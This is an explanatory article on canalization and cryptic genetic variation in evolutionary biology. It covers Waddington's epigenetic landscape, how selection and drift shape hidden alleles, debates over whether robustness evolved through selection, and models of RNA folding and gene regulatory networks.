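# Canalization and Cryptic Genetic Variation: What Happens When Organisms Meet Conditions They Were Not Selected For

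## What canalization and hidden genetic variation are

Canalization is the evolved resistance of an organism's development to disturbance. A fertilized egg usually grows into much the same adult even if its surroundings are a little too warm or too cold, or if it carries a few unusual gene variants. Members of a population can therefore look alike despite having genetic differences, and biologists call the differences that have no visible effect cryptic genetic variation. When conditions move far from those in which the population evolved, the effects can appear, and individuals that looked alike begin to differ in heritable ways. Evolutionary biologists study this variation because it might let a population adapt quickly to a changed world. Medical geneticists study it because it might also explain why some diseases become more common under modern conditions.

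The British embryologist and geneticist Conrad Hal Waddington named canalization in the early 1940s. Biologists now accept that hidden variation exists, but they disagree about how much of it canalization explains.

### The genetic vocabulary

An organism's genotype is its genetic makeup. Its phenotype is the set of characteristics it has, such as its size, shape and chemistry. Waddington (1942), in *The epigenotype*, pointed out that a web of developmental processes lies between the two. These processes can hide genetic variation by producing the same phenotype from different genotypes.

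A gene's position on a chromosome is its locus, and the different versions of a gene are its alleles. Most animals carry two copies of each gene, one from each parent, so a locus with alleles A and a allows three genotypes: AA, Aa and aa. If Aa individuals look just like AA individuals, the allele a is recessive.

Mutation introduces new alleles, and natural selection makes some of them more common and others rarer. Allele frequencies also change by genetic drift, which is random fluctuation that arises because a finite population passes on only a sample of its alleles each generation. An allele with no effect on survival or reproduction changes in frequency by drift alone. Many traits are under stabilizing selection, which favours an intermediate phenotype over departures in either direction. Human birth weight is the textbook example, since very light and very heavy babies have historically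 survived less often than babies in between.

An allele's effect can depend on which variants of other genes are present, which is called epistasis. In mice, one gene determines whether the pigment in the fur is black or brown, but its alleles make no difference in an albino mouse, which produces no pigment. When the effect depends on the environment instead, geneticists call this a gene-by-environment interaction. For example, two varieties of wheat may yield equally in a wet year and very differently in a dry one. An allele that affects fitness in one environment or genetic background but not in another is called conditionally neutral.

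Selection can change a population only if offspring resemble their parents. The part of the variation in a trait that offspring inherit predictably, and on which selection can act, is the additive genetic variance, or VA. For a single locus in a randomly mating population, where Aa falls midway between AA and aa, it is

VA = 2p(1 − p)e²

Here p is the frequency of one allele and e is half the difference in phenotype between AA and aa. Hidden variation can appear suddenly because a change in conditions can alter e within the lifetime of the individuals that experience it, whereas p usually takes generations to change.

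### Waddington's idea and his landscape

By 1942 most geneticists had rejected the inheritance of acquired characters, the idea that changes in an animal's body during its life pass to its young. Waddington agreed that the evidence for it was inadequate, but he doubted that selection among random mutations fully explained how well organisms fit their surroundings. He proposed that biologists look at development, arguing that natural selection had adjusted developmental reactions to bring about "one definite end-result regardless of minor variations in conditions". In *Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character* (1953), he widened the list of disturbances to "slight abnormalities of the genotype or of the external environment" and reported a selection experiment on fruit flies that built on the idea.

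In almost any species, it is easy to see that development is stable against small disturbances. The proposal also claims that natural selection made it stable, which is much harder to establish and is the subject of most of the later dispute.

Waddington illustrated canalization with a picture he called the epigenetic landscape. Navis's *Epigenetic Landscape* traces it from a 1940 sketch by John Piper of a river running down into a delta to the well-known drawings in Waddington's 1957 book *The Strategy of the Genes*. A ball at the top of a slope represents a cell that has not yet specialized. The slope divides into valleys, each leading to one type of tissue, and the ball rolls down one branch after another until it reaches the bottom as, say, part of the eye or the gut. The ridges represent canalization. A ball nudged partway up the side of a valley rolls back, and only a large push carries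 it over into the next one. A companion drawing shows the surface from underneath, where pegs in the ground represent genes. Strings run from the pegs to the surface and pull it into hills and valleys. The strings are also tied to one another, so the shape depends on the combined pull of many genes.

The underside can also illustrate hidden variation. The strings may differ in thickness and arrangement between two individuals whose surfaces have nearly the same shape, so the ball takes the same route in both. If one main string is cut in each, the two surfaces may sag in different places.

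*Towards a mathematical framework for modelling cell fate dynamics* (Vittadello, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) lists several serious gaps in Waddington's landscape. All cells share one landscape, which leaves out signals between cells and the influence of the environment. The hills are fixed, although the conditions inside and around a cell change as it develops. Chance events among molecules are hard to include. A ball that only rolls downhill can never return to where it began, as a cell does in each cycle of growth and division. *Modeling and Visualizing Cell Type Switching* (2014) adds that the landscape gives no probability for any transition, and that the ball would have to roll uphill to represent a specialized cell returning to an unspecialized state, which biologists have documented. Waddington himself cautioned that the landscape was an abstraction and not open to rigorous interpretation.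 For the study of hidden variation, the missing environment is probably the worst omission, because the landscape conveys why a small disturbance leaves no trace but doesn't help predict which outside conditions would reshape the surface.

The Russian zoologist Ivan Schmalhausen (1884–1963), whom Levit (2007) places among the founders of evolutionary developmental biology in Russia, worked on the same problem as Waddington in the same years and gave stabilizing selection the central role in his theory. The evolutionary geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky came to hidden variation by studying wild populations. In 1941 he wrote of "a store of concealed genetic variability", and named J. B. S. Haldane and N. J. Shapiro as others who held the view. This store was meant to explain how a population could already have variation that is useful in an environment it has never encountered. A population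 can conceal much variation in recessive alleles. If a recessive allele has a frequency of 1 percent, nearly 2 percent of individuals carry one copy without showing its effect, while only one individual in 10,000 has the two copies needed to show it.

### Cryptic genetic variation

Cryptic genetic variation consists of genetic differences that have little or no effect under usual conditions but produce heritable differences under rare ones. The conditions must be rare because selection regularly acts on variation that common conditions expose. For example, a wheat allele that matters only in dry years is not cryptic if every third year is dry. But if the population has almost never experienced drought, selection has not had regular opportunities to act on the allele, which may have drifted to any frequency.

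A made-up example shows how identical phenotypes can become different. Suppose the trait is the number of bristles on a fly, and alleles A and a are equally common.

| Genotype | Share of population | Bristles in the usual environment | Bristles in the new environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 1/4 | 20 | 18 |
| Aa | 1/2 | 20 | 20 |
| aa | 1/4 | 20 | 22 |

In the usual environment every fly has 20 bristles, so VA is zero. Selection on bristle number cannot favor one genotype over another, and an observer cannot distinguish them by counting bristles. In the new environment e is 2, so VA becomes 2 × ½ × ½ × 2², which is 2, without any new mutation. The average is still 20, but flies now vary around it. Because this variation is heritable, selection for more bristles would now increase the frequency of allele a.

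Geneticists use the term in two senses, and the example fits both. Molecular geneticists mean particular alleles that have no visible effect until conditions change. Quantitative geneticists, who study measurable traits without necessarily knowing the genes involved, mean an increase in VA when conditions change, which they can estimate from how closely relatives resemble each other.

The senses do not always apply together. If the three genotypes had 19.5, 20 and 20.5 bristles on average in the usual environment, VA would rise sixteenfold in the new one, from 0.125 to 2, although the locus was never silent. Conversely, if allele a were silent at first but had a frequency of one in a thousand, its exposure would raise VA by less than 0.01, far too little for most experiments to detect. A new environment can also shrink the effects of other loci while it exposes silent ones, so that total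 VA falls. Finding no rise in VA therefore does not show that silent variants are absent.

The definition doesn't imply that the exposed differences are useful. The review *Why does the magnitude of genotype‐by‐environment interaction vary?* (2018) argues that variants that selection has never tested should shift a trait in random directions, including harmful ones. It also predicts the pattern in the table, where genotypes respond alike across familiar environments but differ sharply in an unfamiliar one.

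### Canalization, robustness and buffering

Writers often use robustness, canalization and buffering interchangeably, which has caused much confusion. Robustness is low sensitivity to a particular disturbance, however it arose. Describing an organism as robust is informative only if one names the trait and the disturbance, because a fly's wing may keep its shape through a heat wave but lose it after a mutation. Canalization is robustness that evolved because selection favoured it, so calling a trait canalized is a claim about its evolutionary history. Buffering is any mechanism that reduces the effect of a mutation or disturbance on the phenotype. Duplicate genes can buffer, since one copy may cover for the loss of the other, and so can Hsp90, a protein that helps other proteins fold correctly. A capacitor is a gene or protein that normally hides variation at many other genes and reveals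 it when impaired. Cryptic genetic variation is a collection of alleles in a population rather than a property of development or a mechanism.

Robustness can exist without selection for it. In the early twentieth century, geneticists debated why most new harmful mutations are recessive, meaning that one normal copy of the gene is enough. Ronald Fisher thought that selection had favoured other genes that suppressed the mutations' effects. Sewall Wright thought that recessiveness followed from biochemistry, because half the usual amount of an enzyme often has nearly the full effect, and later research supported him. Similarly, the activity of Fgf8, a gene that helps to shape the face, can fall to about 40 percent of normal before the face changes form. When a trait barely changes over some range of gene activity, genetic differences within that range stay hidden, whatever made the trait insensitive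 to them.

A shock can release heritable variation even if the normal state has not evolved to resist mutation. Suppose that ten loci can influence a trait. Under usual conditions, variants at loci 1 to 5 change it by one unit and variants at loci 6 to 10 have no effect. Under new conditions, the two groups exchange roles. A new mutation at a random locus has an even chance of affecting the trait in either set of conditions, so the usual state is no more robust to mutation than the new one. But stabilizing selection has kept the variants at loci 1 to 5 at a frequency of, say, 1 percent, while those at loci 6 to 10 have drifted to, say, 30 percent. VA is therefore about 0.1 under the usual conditions and 2.1 under the new ones. This roughly twentyfold increase occurs because selection had reduced variation only at the loci that affect the trait under usual conditions.

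A fair test of whether a gene buffers mutations needs mutations that selection has not already sorted. *Histone Variant HTZ1 Shows Extensive Epistasis with, but Does Not Increase Robustness* (2013) reports such a test in yeast. HTZ1 encodes one of the proteins around which the cell winds its DNA. The experimenters compared yeast lines that had accumulated natural mutations under minimal selection, with and without a working copy of the gene. If HTZ1 buffered mutations, the lines should have differed more from one another without it, but they differed in cell shape to a similar extent either way. The effects of particular mutations did depend on whether HTZ1 was present, which is epistasis, but losing the gene did not make the effects of mutations larger overall. Losing it did increase variation within each line, and the experimenters concluded that the normal gene protects cells against small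 differences in their immediate surroundings. A gene can therefore buffer one kind of disturbance without buffering others. The study covers only one gene, so other candidates need their own tests.

None of this refutes canalization, which has some evidence of a different type. *Cryptic Genetic Variation in Evolutionary Developmental Genetics* (2016) describes an old finding that normal mice almost always have 18 or 19 secondary whiskers on each side of the snout. Mice with the *Tabby* mutation have fewer on average, but their number also varies much more, from 12 to 20. An increase in variation among individuals under new conditions is called decanalization when it reflects a loss of developmental stability. The whisker counts suggest that something in normal development keeps the number steady and that the mutation disrupts it, but they cannot show whether selection produced that stability.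 The same review describes two difficulties for the theory. Selection for stability would have to work through epistasis, whereas populations ordinarily respond to selection through additive variance. Researchers also have to measure how variability itself varies, which is notoriously hard.

### Novel and stressful environments

Stress and novelty are different, although experiments on hidden variation often use heat, poison or starvation, which makes it easy to conclude that stress releases the variation. A stressful environment lowers survival or reproduction below what the population achieves in the best conditions it normally meets. A novel environment was absent from the population's evolutionary past, or present only in a milder or rarer form. Hard winters are stressful for northern birds but not novel. An island with plentiful food and no predators may be novel to the birds that colonize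 it without being stressful.

The difference matters because hidden variation depends on the rarity of the conditions that expose it. If a stress recurs often, selection removes the alleles that do harm under it and may favour mechanisms that buffer against it. Selection has had no chance to do this under a new condition, so even a harmless one may expose more hidden variation than a frequent stress does.

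Riley, Oostra and Plaistow (2023) asked whether researchers' chances of finding hidden variation depend on what they count as a novel environment, and tried to classify such environments more rigorously. They judged novelty separately from stress and divided it into two kinds. An absolute novel environment contains something the population had never encountered, such as a new pollutant or predator. An extreme novel environment changes the amount or frequency of something familiar, such as temperature. Based on theory, they expected absolute novel environments to release more cryptic variation, since selection may already have shaped responses to milder versions of an extreme one.

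Riley and colleagues then pooled 37 comparisons from 21 studies that had measured genetic variance in both an ancestral and a novel environment. They found no general increase in novel environments, and the kind of novelty made no significant difference, but the design of the studies did. Genetic variance rose in studies that counted all of it, including the parts due to epistasis and to interactions between the two alleles at a locus, and fell in studies that isolated VA. This weakens the case that novelty supplies variation for adaptation, because selection can respond most readily to VA. However, *Increased adaptive potential in novel environments can be predicted from genetic variance* (2026), a study of two species of *Senecio*, plants of the daisy family, suggests that inconsistent use of "stress" and "novelty" and differences in the severity of treatments could have obscured a real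 effect in the pooled data.

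## Population genetics: how variation builds up when selection rarely sees it

An allele that affects fitness only in a rare environment is constantly subject to drift but only briefly to selection. A short calculation shows which of the two determines whether the allele spreads or is lost, and therefore how much hidden variation can build up before a new environment exposes it.

### The threshold between selection and drift

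Suppose that an allele does nothing in the usual environment, but that in a rare environment each copy cuts its carrier's number of offspring by a fraction s. The population meets the rare environment in a fraction p of generations. (In the formula for VA, p was an allele's frequency. In this section q is the frequency.)

Selection changes the ratio of copies of this allele to copies of its alternative, q/(1 − q), only in generations that meet the rare environment. In each of those generations, it multiplies the ratio by 1 − s. This happens about pT times in T generations, so when s is small, the ratio is multiplied overall by very nearly exp(−psT). Selection of constant strength ps in every generation would have the same effect, so selection against the allele averages about ps per generation.

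The strength of drift depends on the effective population size, Ne, which is the size of an idealized, randomly mating population whose allele frequencies would fluctuate as much as those of the real one. Ne is usually smaller than the actual number of individuals because populations occasionally crash and some individuals do most of the breeding. Drift takes about 2Ne generations to change an allele's frequency by a large amount because its random steps partly cancel one another. Steady selection changes the frequency by ps × q(1 − q) per generation, which adds up to 2Ne × ps × q(1 − q) over the same period. If 2Ne × ps is well below 1, selection barely changes the allele's frequency before drift either eliminates the allele or fixes it, so that every member of the population has it. Drift therefore dominates when ps is below roughly 1/(2Ne).

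In a population with an Ne of 100,000, drift outweighs selection when an allele reduces fitness by less than 0.000005 on average. If the population meets the rare environment once in 10,000 generations, an allele that reduces fitness there by 0.01 has an average reduction of 0.000001, so it drifts. An allele that reduces fitness there by 0.5 has an average reduction of 0.00005, ten times the threshold, so selection removes it.

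The threshold is not a sharp line. Ledón-Rettig, Pfennig and colleagues (2014), in *Cryptic Genetic Variation in Natural Populations*, put it at 1/(2Ne), and Masel (2013), in *Q&A*, puts it at 1/Ne. The twofold difference matters little, as a classical result of the geneticist Motoo Kimura makes clear. As *Noise-induced stabilization and fixation in fluctuating environment* (2018) summarizes it, very weak selection hardly changes an allele's chance of fixation, while stronger selection makes the fixation of a harmful allele exponentially unlikely. Relative to a neutral allele, the chance is x/(exp(x) − 1), where x is 4Ne × ps. For the population in the example, this gives:

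| Cost in the rare environment | Average cost per generation | Chance of fixation relative to a neutral allele |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0000001 | 98% |
| 0.01 | 0.000001 | 81% |
| 0.05 | 0.000005 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 0.00005 | less than one ten-millionth |

Below the threshold, the amount of hidden variation depends on mutation and drift. Two copies of a gene differ at a neutral site with a probability of about 4Ne times the mutation rate. With an Ne of 100,000 and a mutation rate of one in 100 million per DNA letter, they differ at about 4 letters in every 1,000, only some of which will have an effect in a given new environment. Above the threshold, mutation-selection balance keeps harmful alleles at a low frequency, roughly the mutation rate divided by ps. These alleles therefore become about ten times more common if the environment that exposes them becomes ten times rarer.

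A large population holds more neutral variation, but selection in it can also act against alleles whose average harm is smaller. Ledón-Rettig and colleagues expect the most hidden variation in large populations that seldom meet the conditions that expose it. Very small populations lose much of their hidden variation to drift, and some of the alleles that become fixed in them are harmful.

### When the average misleads

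Averaging works only if an allele passes through many exposures before drift fixes or eliminates it. Any two copies of a neutral gene descend from a common ancestral copy that existed, on average, 2Ne generations ago, a period called the neutral coalescence time. A new neutral allele that eventually becomes fixed takes about twice as long, or 400,000 generations in the example, and is exposed to the rare environment about 40 times along the way. Forty exposures reduce an allele's ratio to the alternative to two-thirds of what it would have been if each exposure lowers its relative fitness by 1%, and to less than a trillionth if each lowers it by 50%.

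If Ne is 1,000 and the environment stays the same, a neutral allele that becomes fixed needs only about 4,000 generations to do so, while the exposures are still 10,000 generations apart. If the exposures come at regular intervals, roughly six in ten such alleles arise and become fixed between one exposure and the next. The size of s doesn't affect the spread of those alleles, so even one that kills every carrier in the rare environment can become fixed.

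The average ps is misleading for such an allele. Selection against a conditionally lethal allele is absent until the environment occurs, and then every carrier dies. If 30 percent of gene copies are of the lethal type at that moment, the allele disappears in one generation. If all of them are, the population dies out. The average ps for this allele is 0.0001, below the new threshold of 0.0005, which correctly implies that the allele drifts but also suggests a slight, steady disadvantage. A more exact average uses the logarithm of 1 − s, but for a lethal allele it is infinite, which wrongly implies that the allele can never become fixed, however rare the exposures.

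Mathematical work on changing environments supports the point that timing matters as well as average fitness. Danino (2017), in *Fixation and absorption in a fluctuating environment*, derives formulas in which an allele's fate depends on its average fitness and on the size and duration of the fluctuations in its fitness. Ashcroft, Altrock and Galla (2014), in *Fixation in finite populations evolving in fluctuating environments*, needed one approximation for environments that switch quickly and another for those that switch slowly. They also found that an allele can be more likely to reach fixation when the environment alternates between two states than in either state alone. *Progress and open problems in evolutionary dynamics* (2018) reports that harmful mutations are more likely to reach fixation in fluctuating environments than in constant ones.

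The same value of p can also describe very different histories. A population might meet a single cold year once in 10,000 generations, or a cold spell of 100 generations once in a million. If its Ne is 100,000, the single cold years recur many times within a coalescence time. The long spells are much further apart than a coalescence time, so an allele that fails badly in the cold could spread through the whole population between them.

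### Genes that organisms seldom use

Selection also weakens when a trait appears in only some individuals. Ledón-Rettig and colleagues draw on models of this by Kawecki (1994) and by Van Dyken and Wade (2010). A gene that affects only a conditional trait, such as a defence that an animal develops when it detects a predator, is not under selection in individuals that don't develop the trait. The less often the trait appears, the more mutations should therefore accumulate in such genes. Van Dyken and Wade found that it makes little difference whether a given fraction of individuals express a gene in every generation or all individuals express it in that fraction of generations. The two cases must differ when the generations that express the gene become very rare, because a gene that even a few individuals use in each generation is always under some selection.

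Van Dyken and Wade also found more drift in conditionally expressed genes, whose allele frequencies differed more between repeated simulation runs. They did not expect this extra drift to matter much in populations with an Ne above about 1,000.

DNA sequences support the basic prediction. The fruit-fly gene *bicoid* helps determine which end of the embryo becomes the head. Only mothers use it, when they supply their eggs, so selection acts on it in only half the population. *Maternal Expression Relaxes Constraint on Innovation of the Anterior Determinant, bicoid* compares its variation with that of a related gene, *zen*, and finds that mother-only expression explains most of the difference, without assuming that mutations are more harmful in one gene than in the other. *Inferring Adaptive Codon Preference to Understand Sources of Selection Shaping Codon Usage* examines genes that an organism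 uses only in a social stage of its life cycle, which it skips in most generations. Different DNA sequences can encode the same protein, and organisms tend to favor some of these sequences over others. This preference was weaker in the social-stage genes, as expected if selection on them had been relaxed.

Such comparisons can't establish that conditional use caused the extra variation. Conditional traits may evolve most readily from genes that are already under weak constraint, a possibility that Ledón-Rettig and colleagues also raise. In that case, the variation came before the conditional use.

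The calculation also assumes that the allele affects no other trait. Most genes affect several traits, and a variant with no visible effect on one may be under selection through another. Duveau and Félix (2012), in *Role of Pleiotropy in the Evolution of a Cryptic Developmental Variation*, found a case in the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. The worm normally builds its vulva, through which it lays eggs, from three particular cells, and the strains N2 and AB1 both do this reliably. But when both strains carried the same mutation in a gene for a signal receptor, the N2 worms recruited fewer cells than the AB1 worms. Duveau and Félix traced about half of this difference to a single variant of the gene *nath-10*.

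The N2 version of the gene probably arose in the laboratory. It affects the number of offspring and the speed of reproduction, and worms that carried it outcompeted others under laboratory conditions. Selection therefore favoured the variant even though its effect on the vulva was hidden. One case from a domesticated strain cannot show how common this is, but it shows that an allele with a hidden effect on one trait did not necessarily reach its present frequency by drift.

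### Release without a buffer

In *Evolution of Phenotypic Robustness*, Hermisson and Wagner object to a common way of inferring canalization from the release of hidden variation. Biologists have often reasoned that if a shock makes a trait more variable, normal development must have been holding the variation back. Hermisson and Wagner argue that this inference relies on alleles that selection has already sorted, as in the ten-locus example of the previous section. They set out the full theory in a 2004 paper in *Genetics*.

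The ten-locus example was extreme because half of its loci were silent at any one time, but the argument also works if every locus always has some effect. Suppose that allele frequencies are in mutation-selection balance and that two loci affect a trait, with effects (e) of 1 and 3. Selection against a rare allele increases with the square of its effect, so the allele with the smaller effect will be nine times as common. If the frequencies are 0.9 percent and 0.1 percent, the formula 2q(1 − q)e² gives each locus a variance of about 0.018, for a total of about 0.036.

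If a new environment swaps the two effects, the common allele has an effect of 3 and contributes 0.161 to VA, while the rare one contributes 0.002. VA rises about 4.5-fold, to 0.163. But a new mutation at a random locus still has the same average effect, so development has not become more sensitive to mutation.

Genetic variance generally increases when conditions reshuffle a fixed set of effects among loci in this kind of balance. Each locus's contribution is multiplied by the square of its new effect divided by the square of its old one. Because the set of effects is unchanged, these multipliers have a product of 1, and positive numbers whose product is 1 have an average of at least 1. In the example, the multipliers are 9 and 1/9, with an average of 4.6. Either a major mutation (through epistasis) or a change in the surroundings (through gene-by-environment interaction) can cause the reshuffle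 and release variation without an evolved buffer.

Older analyses missed this because they relied on a model with only one underlying quantity. In the 1950s and 1960s the geneticist J. M. Rendel treated a trait such as bristle number as a function of this quantity, which he called the liability. Where the curve relating liability to phenotype is flat, differences in liability don't affect the phenotype, and Rendel called such a stretch a zone of canalization. A shock that moves the population onto a steeper part of the curve exposes these differences. In this model, a shock must either magnify the effects of all alleles or shrink them all, so a rise in variance always means that the trait has become more sensitive. If several underlying quantities matter, the slope can become steeper in one direction and gentler in another, so a rise in variance doesn't necessarily mean that.

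Hermisson and Wagner argue that this bias could account for all the classic cases of released variation if the strength of epistasis varies enough from locus to locus. They found signs of this in every case where researchers had suspected canalization. One experiment they cite comes closer to avoiding the bias. Gibson and van Helden (1997) measured the halteres, the small balancing organs behind a fly's wings, in lines from different populations. The normal lines differed through drift or because selection had favoured different sizes, so selection towards a shared optimum had not reduced the variation among them. Introducing a mutation that alters the haltere did not increase variation among the lines.

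This result is consistent with the argument, but it concerns one organ and one mutation. The argument shows that an increase in variation is poor evidence for buffers on its own, but it doesn't rule them out. In the pooled studies that Riley and colleagues examined, VA did not generally rise in novel environments, which counts somewhat against a theory in which release should be common. Perhaps many of the environments changed allele effects too little, or changed them all in the same direction. The populations may also have been far from the balance that the calculation assumes.

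Masel similarly defines capacitors by their many epistatic interactions rather than by any general protection against mutation. Disabling a gene may reveal some variants and hide others, leaving the organism no more sensitive to mutation overall, as happened with HTZ1 in yeast. The intact gene still hides particular variants from selection, so they can accumulate. As late as 2013, *Histone Variant HTZ1 Shows Extensive Epistasis with, but Does Not Increase Robustness* noted that nobody had yet shown that a specific gene product increases robustness to naturally occurring mutations.

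### Harmful, symmetrical or useful?

The amount of stored variation doesn't determine whether its release will help. Theorists make three different predictions, largely because they assume different histories of exposure to selection.

The most pessimistic prediction is that the released variants will be mostly harmful. If selection has had no effect on them, they resemble a random sample of new mutations, and most mutations that affect an organism's functioning impair it. In the worm *C. elegans*, for example, about 99.9 percent of individuals are hermaphrodites, which can fertilize their own eggs, so selection seldom acts on genes that only males use. Ledón-Rettig and colleagues attribute the males' poor mating efficiency, relative to related species with separate sexes, to mutations in these genes. They also cite wild radish, fruit flies and the water flea *Daphnia*, in which mutations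 that accumulated under relaxed conditions appear to have lowered fitness under stress. A small population in a wholly new environment should fare worst, because drift will have fixed some of the harmful alleles.

Eshel and Matessi (1998) modelled how hidden variants affect a trait when a particular environment reveals them, and found that the effects depend on the population's history. If the population rarely encountered that environment in the past, or selection there was weak, the effects spread widely and symmetrically around the old average, and few of them suit the new conditions. If the population encountered it often, or selection was strong, the effects cover a narrower range, and their average shifts in the direction that selection favoured before. The population is then partly adapted in advance, but only to conditions that favour the same direction again.

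Hidden alleles can have symmetrical effects on a trait and still mostly reduce fitness. For example, they might lengthen some birds' beaks and shorten others' in equal measure. If the best length has not changed, every departure from it does harm, but if it has increased, the alleles for longer beaks become useful. Predicting harm, unlike predicting symmetry, therefore requires an assumption about what the new environment favours.

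Masel's argument, which she first modelled in 2006, is the most hopeful about hidden variation's value for adaptation. New mutations, she notes, tend to be either destructive or slight in their effects, with few in between, and adaptation comes from the slight ones. Hidden variants are also seldom perfectly hidden. For example, a cell may occasionally make the altered protein by mistake, so that selection acts weakly on the variant in every generation. This weak selection can remove destructive variants while leaving those with slight effects.

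An example using the earlier numbers shows the size of the benefit. Suppose 90 percent of new mutations at hidden sites are destructive and reduce fitness by 0.5 when fully expressed, while 10 percent are tinkering and reduce it by 0.01. Suppose also that one in 100 tinkering mutations, and no destructive ones, would be useful in some future environment. Useful mutations then make up 0.1 percent of all new ones. If each variant is expressed at one ten-thousandth of full strength and its effect shrinks in proportion, the average reductions in fitness are again 0.00005 and 0.000001. In a population with an Ne of 100,000, practically no destructive variants become common, while tinkering ones drift. Useful variants therefore make up about 1 percent of those that become common, which is still a small share but ten times their share of new mutations.

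The purge also works only within a certain range of leakage. With these fitness effects and this population size, destructive variants would drift too if expression were below about 1 part in 100,000, and selection would begin to remove the tinkering ones if it were above about 1 part in 2,000. That is a fiftyfold range, so the level of leakage need not be especially precise. In smaller populations the range shifts to higher expression, and the same leakage may remove nothing. The calculation also assumes that harm shrinks in proportion to expression, which may not hold for some mutations. For instance, a faulty protein might do no harm until it reaches a certain concentration.

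The most important assumption is that variants that are destructive in one environment are destructive in others. This is probably true of a mutation that stops a vital protein from folding. For changes in the size or timing of a trait, past harm may predict little about future harm, and purging could remove alleles that the next environment would favour. If a buffer is general, different kinds of stress may expose the variants it hides, and each stress may favour a different direction of change. Ledón-Rettig and colleagues suspect that these hidden variants would resemble variants that selection has rarely touched, with a broad range of effects, few of them useful.

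To test these expectations in the wild, researchers need to know how often a population met the exposing conditions, how severe those conditions were, and the population's effective size and hidden variation. Tree rings could provide the history of drought, and charcoal in lake sediments could provide the history of fire. In 2014, Ledón-Rettig and colleagues knew of no study that had measured population size, past selection and hidden variation together.

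## Models of gene networks and RNA: many genotypes, one outcome

Population genetics takes an allele's effect in each environment as given, so it cannot explain why an allele affects the phenotype in some environments but not others. Explaining this requires models in which the phenotype results from a process, such as a molecule folding or genes switching one another on and off. Theorists have used such models to follow hidden variation over thousands of simulated generations and to study whether robustness can arise without selection for a particular phenotype.

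### Many sequences, one fold

RNA is a chain of four kinds of units called bases, abbreviated A, C, G and U. G can pair with C, A with U and, more weakly, G with U, so the chain folds back on itself. An RNA molecule therefore has both a genotype, its sequence, and a phenotype, its structure, as *Degeneracy and genetic assimilation in RNA evolution* points out. Modellers usually reduce the structure to a list of base pairs, because a computer can predict that list quickly from the sequence.

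An RNA chain of 30 bases has about 10¹⁸ possible sequences but only about 45 million possible structures, an average of more than 20 billion sequences per structure. The sequences are spread very unevenly across the structures. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* reports that for chains of this length made only of G and C, about a tenth of the structures account for over 93 percent of the sequences.

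Each RNA sequence of 30 bases has 90 neighbours that differ from it by one mutation, since each base can change to any of three others. Some of these neighbours fold the same way, and so do some of their own neighbours. A set of genotypes that share a phenotype and are linked by single mutations is called a genotype network, or neutral network. Under stabilizing selection for one fold, a population can spread through the network one harmless mutation at a time while its phenotype stays fixed.

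The spreading matters because a harmless mutation can change the effect of the next one. Suppose that a G at one position pairs with a C at another. If the G mutates to A, the pair breaks, because A does not pair with C. But if the C has already mutated to U, which also pairs with G, the same change from G to A produces an A–U pair. The two starting sequences fold alike, but the mutation disrupts only one of them, which is a simple case of epistasis. Similarly, a harmless change in an unpaired stretch may create a potential partner for a distant base, so that one further mutation produces a fold that the ancestor could not have reached in a single step.

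Andreas Wagner (2007), who is not Hermisson's coauthor, measured in *Robustness and evolvability* how much the folds one mutation away differ across a genotype network. For each of 25,000 structures, he sampled 100 sequences with that structure and recorded every new fold one mutation away from each sequence. He then divided the number of distinct new folds around all 100 sequences by the sum of the 100 separate counts. This ratio would be 0.01 if every sequence could reach the same folds and 1 if no two sequences could reach any of the same folds. The median was 0.6, so a population's position in the network largely determines which new folds its next mutations can produce.

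### Wagner's model of a gene network

In the 1990s Wagner also devised a model of genes that regulate one another, and most later simulations of canalization descend from it. Each gene is either on (+1) or off (−1). A weight w_ij gives the effect of gene j on gene i, with a positive weight for activation, a negative one for repression and zero for no effect. Each gene's next state is the sign of the weighted sum of its inputs:

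s_i(t + 1) = sign(Σ_j w_ij s_j(t))

Development starts from a fixed pattern of active and inactive genes, which represents signals from the mother or from neighbouring cells. The model then applies the rule repeatedly until the pattern stops changing. The table of weights is the genotype, and the final pattern is the phenotype.

Two networks can differ without the difference showing. For example, gene 1 may receive inputs from two active genes, with weights of 1 and 1 in one network and 2 and −1 in the other.

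| Weights | Both inputs present | First input deleted |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 + 1 = 2, so gene 1 is on | 1, so gene 1 stays on |
| (2, −1) | 2 − 1 = 1, so gene 1 is on | −1, so gene 1 turns off |

In a population that contains both networks, gene 1 is on in every individual, so selection on its state cannot favour either set of weights. Deleting the first input makes individuals differ, and their offspring inherit the difference. An environment that inactivated the first gene's product would have the same effect without a mutation. However, deleting the second input would leave gene 1 on in both networks, so only some disturbances reveal the difference.

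This model also has genotype networks. In *Phenotypic robustness can increase phenotypic variability after non-genetic perturbations*, Espinosa-Soto, Martin and Wagner (2010) report that single mutations link most or all of the weight tables that produce a given pattern. These networks are largest when the final pattern resembles the starting one, because fewer genes then have to switch.

Wagner's first results seemed to support Waddington, because selection for an optimum had apparently made development robust. In *Does Evolutionary Plasticity Evolve?*, Wagner (1997) found that long periods of stabilizing selection substantially reduced the share of mutations that altered the pattern.

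### Robustness as a by-product

Siegal and Bergman (2002), in *Waddington's canalization revisited*, asked whether the optimum was necessary. They simulated populations of 500 individuals, each with a network of ten genes. Each population started as copies of one founder whose weights were drawn at random. Offspring inherited each gene's full set of input weights from one parent or the other, and about one offspring in ten had a new mutation that replaced one weight with another random number. An individual died if its network failed to settle within 100 steps. Among the rest, fitness fell with distance from the founder's pattern, at a rate Siegal and Bergman could vary.

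Under strong selection for the founder's pattern, networks quickly became less sensitive to mutation and needed fewer steps to settle. Both changes happened about as fast under weaker selection, and even when the final pattern had no effect on fitness. In that last case, development only had to reach some stable end, and the patterns drifted widely while the networks became robust.

In this model, stable development and resistance to mutation go together because networks that settle in few steps also tend to tolerate changed weights. Wagner had already found this correlation in random networks that had never evolved. Parents with robust networks also have an advantage, since more of their offspring settle despite mutations and new combinations of weights. Siegal and Bergman tried to remove this advantage by letting every pair breed until it produced an offspring that survived, but robustness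 still evolved.

The density of connections made a large difference. After 400 generations, networks with 75 percent of the possible connections were less sensitive to mutation than those with 40 percent, which were less sensitive than those with about 14 percent. The densest networks had not started out especially robust, but the share of mutations that left their development stable rose from 73 to 95 percent.

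Selection favoured stable development in these networks, and resistance to mutation evolved as a by-product. If real networks behave this way, the steadiness of normal development is not evidence that selection for a particular phenotype produced it. Siegal and Bergman concede that in nature stable development is seldom the only requirement on a trait. Their best candidate for an exception is a species colonizing a territory with almost unlimited resources. The more useful conclusion is that ordinary stabilizing selection combines selection for a stable result with selection for a particular result, and that the first may account for most of the effect because it acts quickly.

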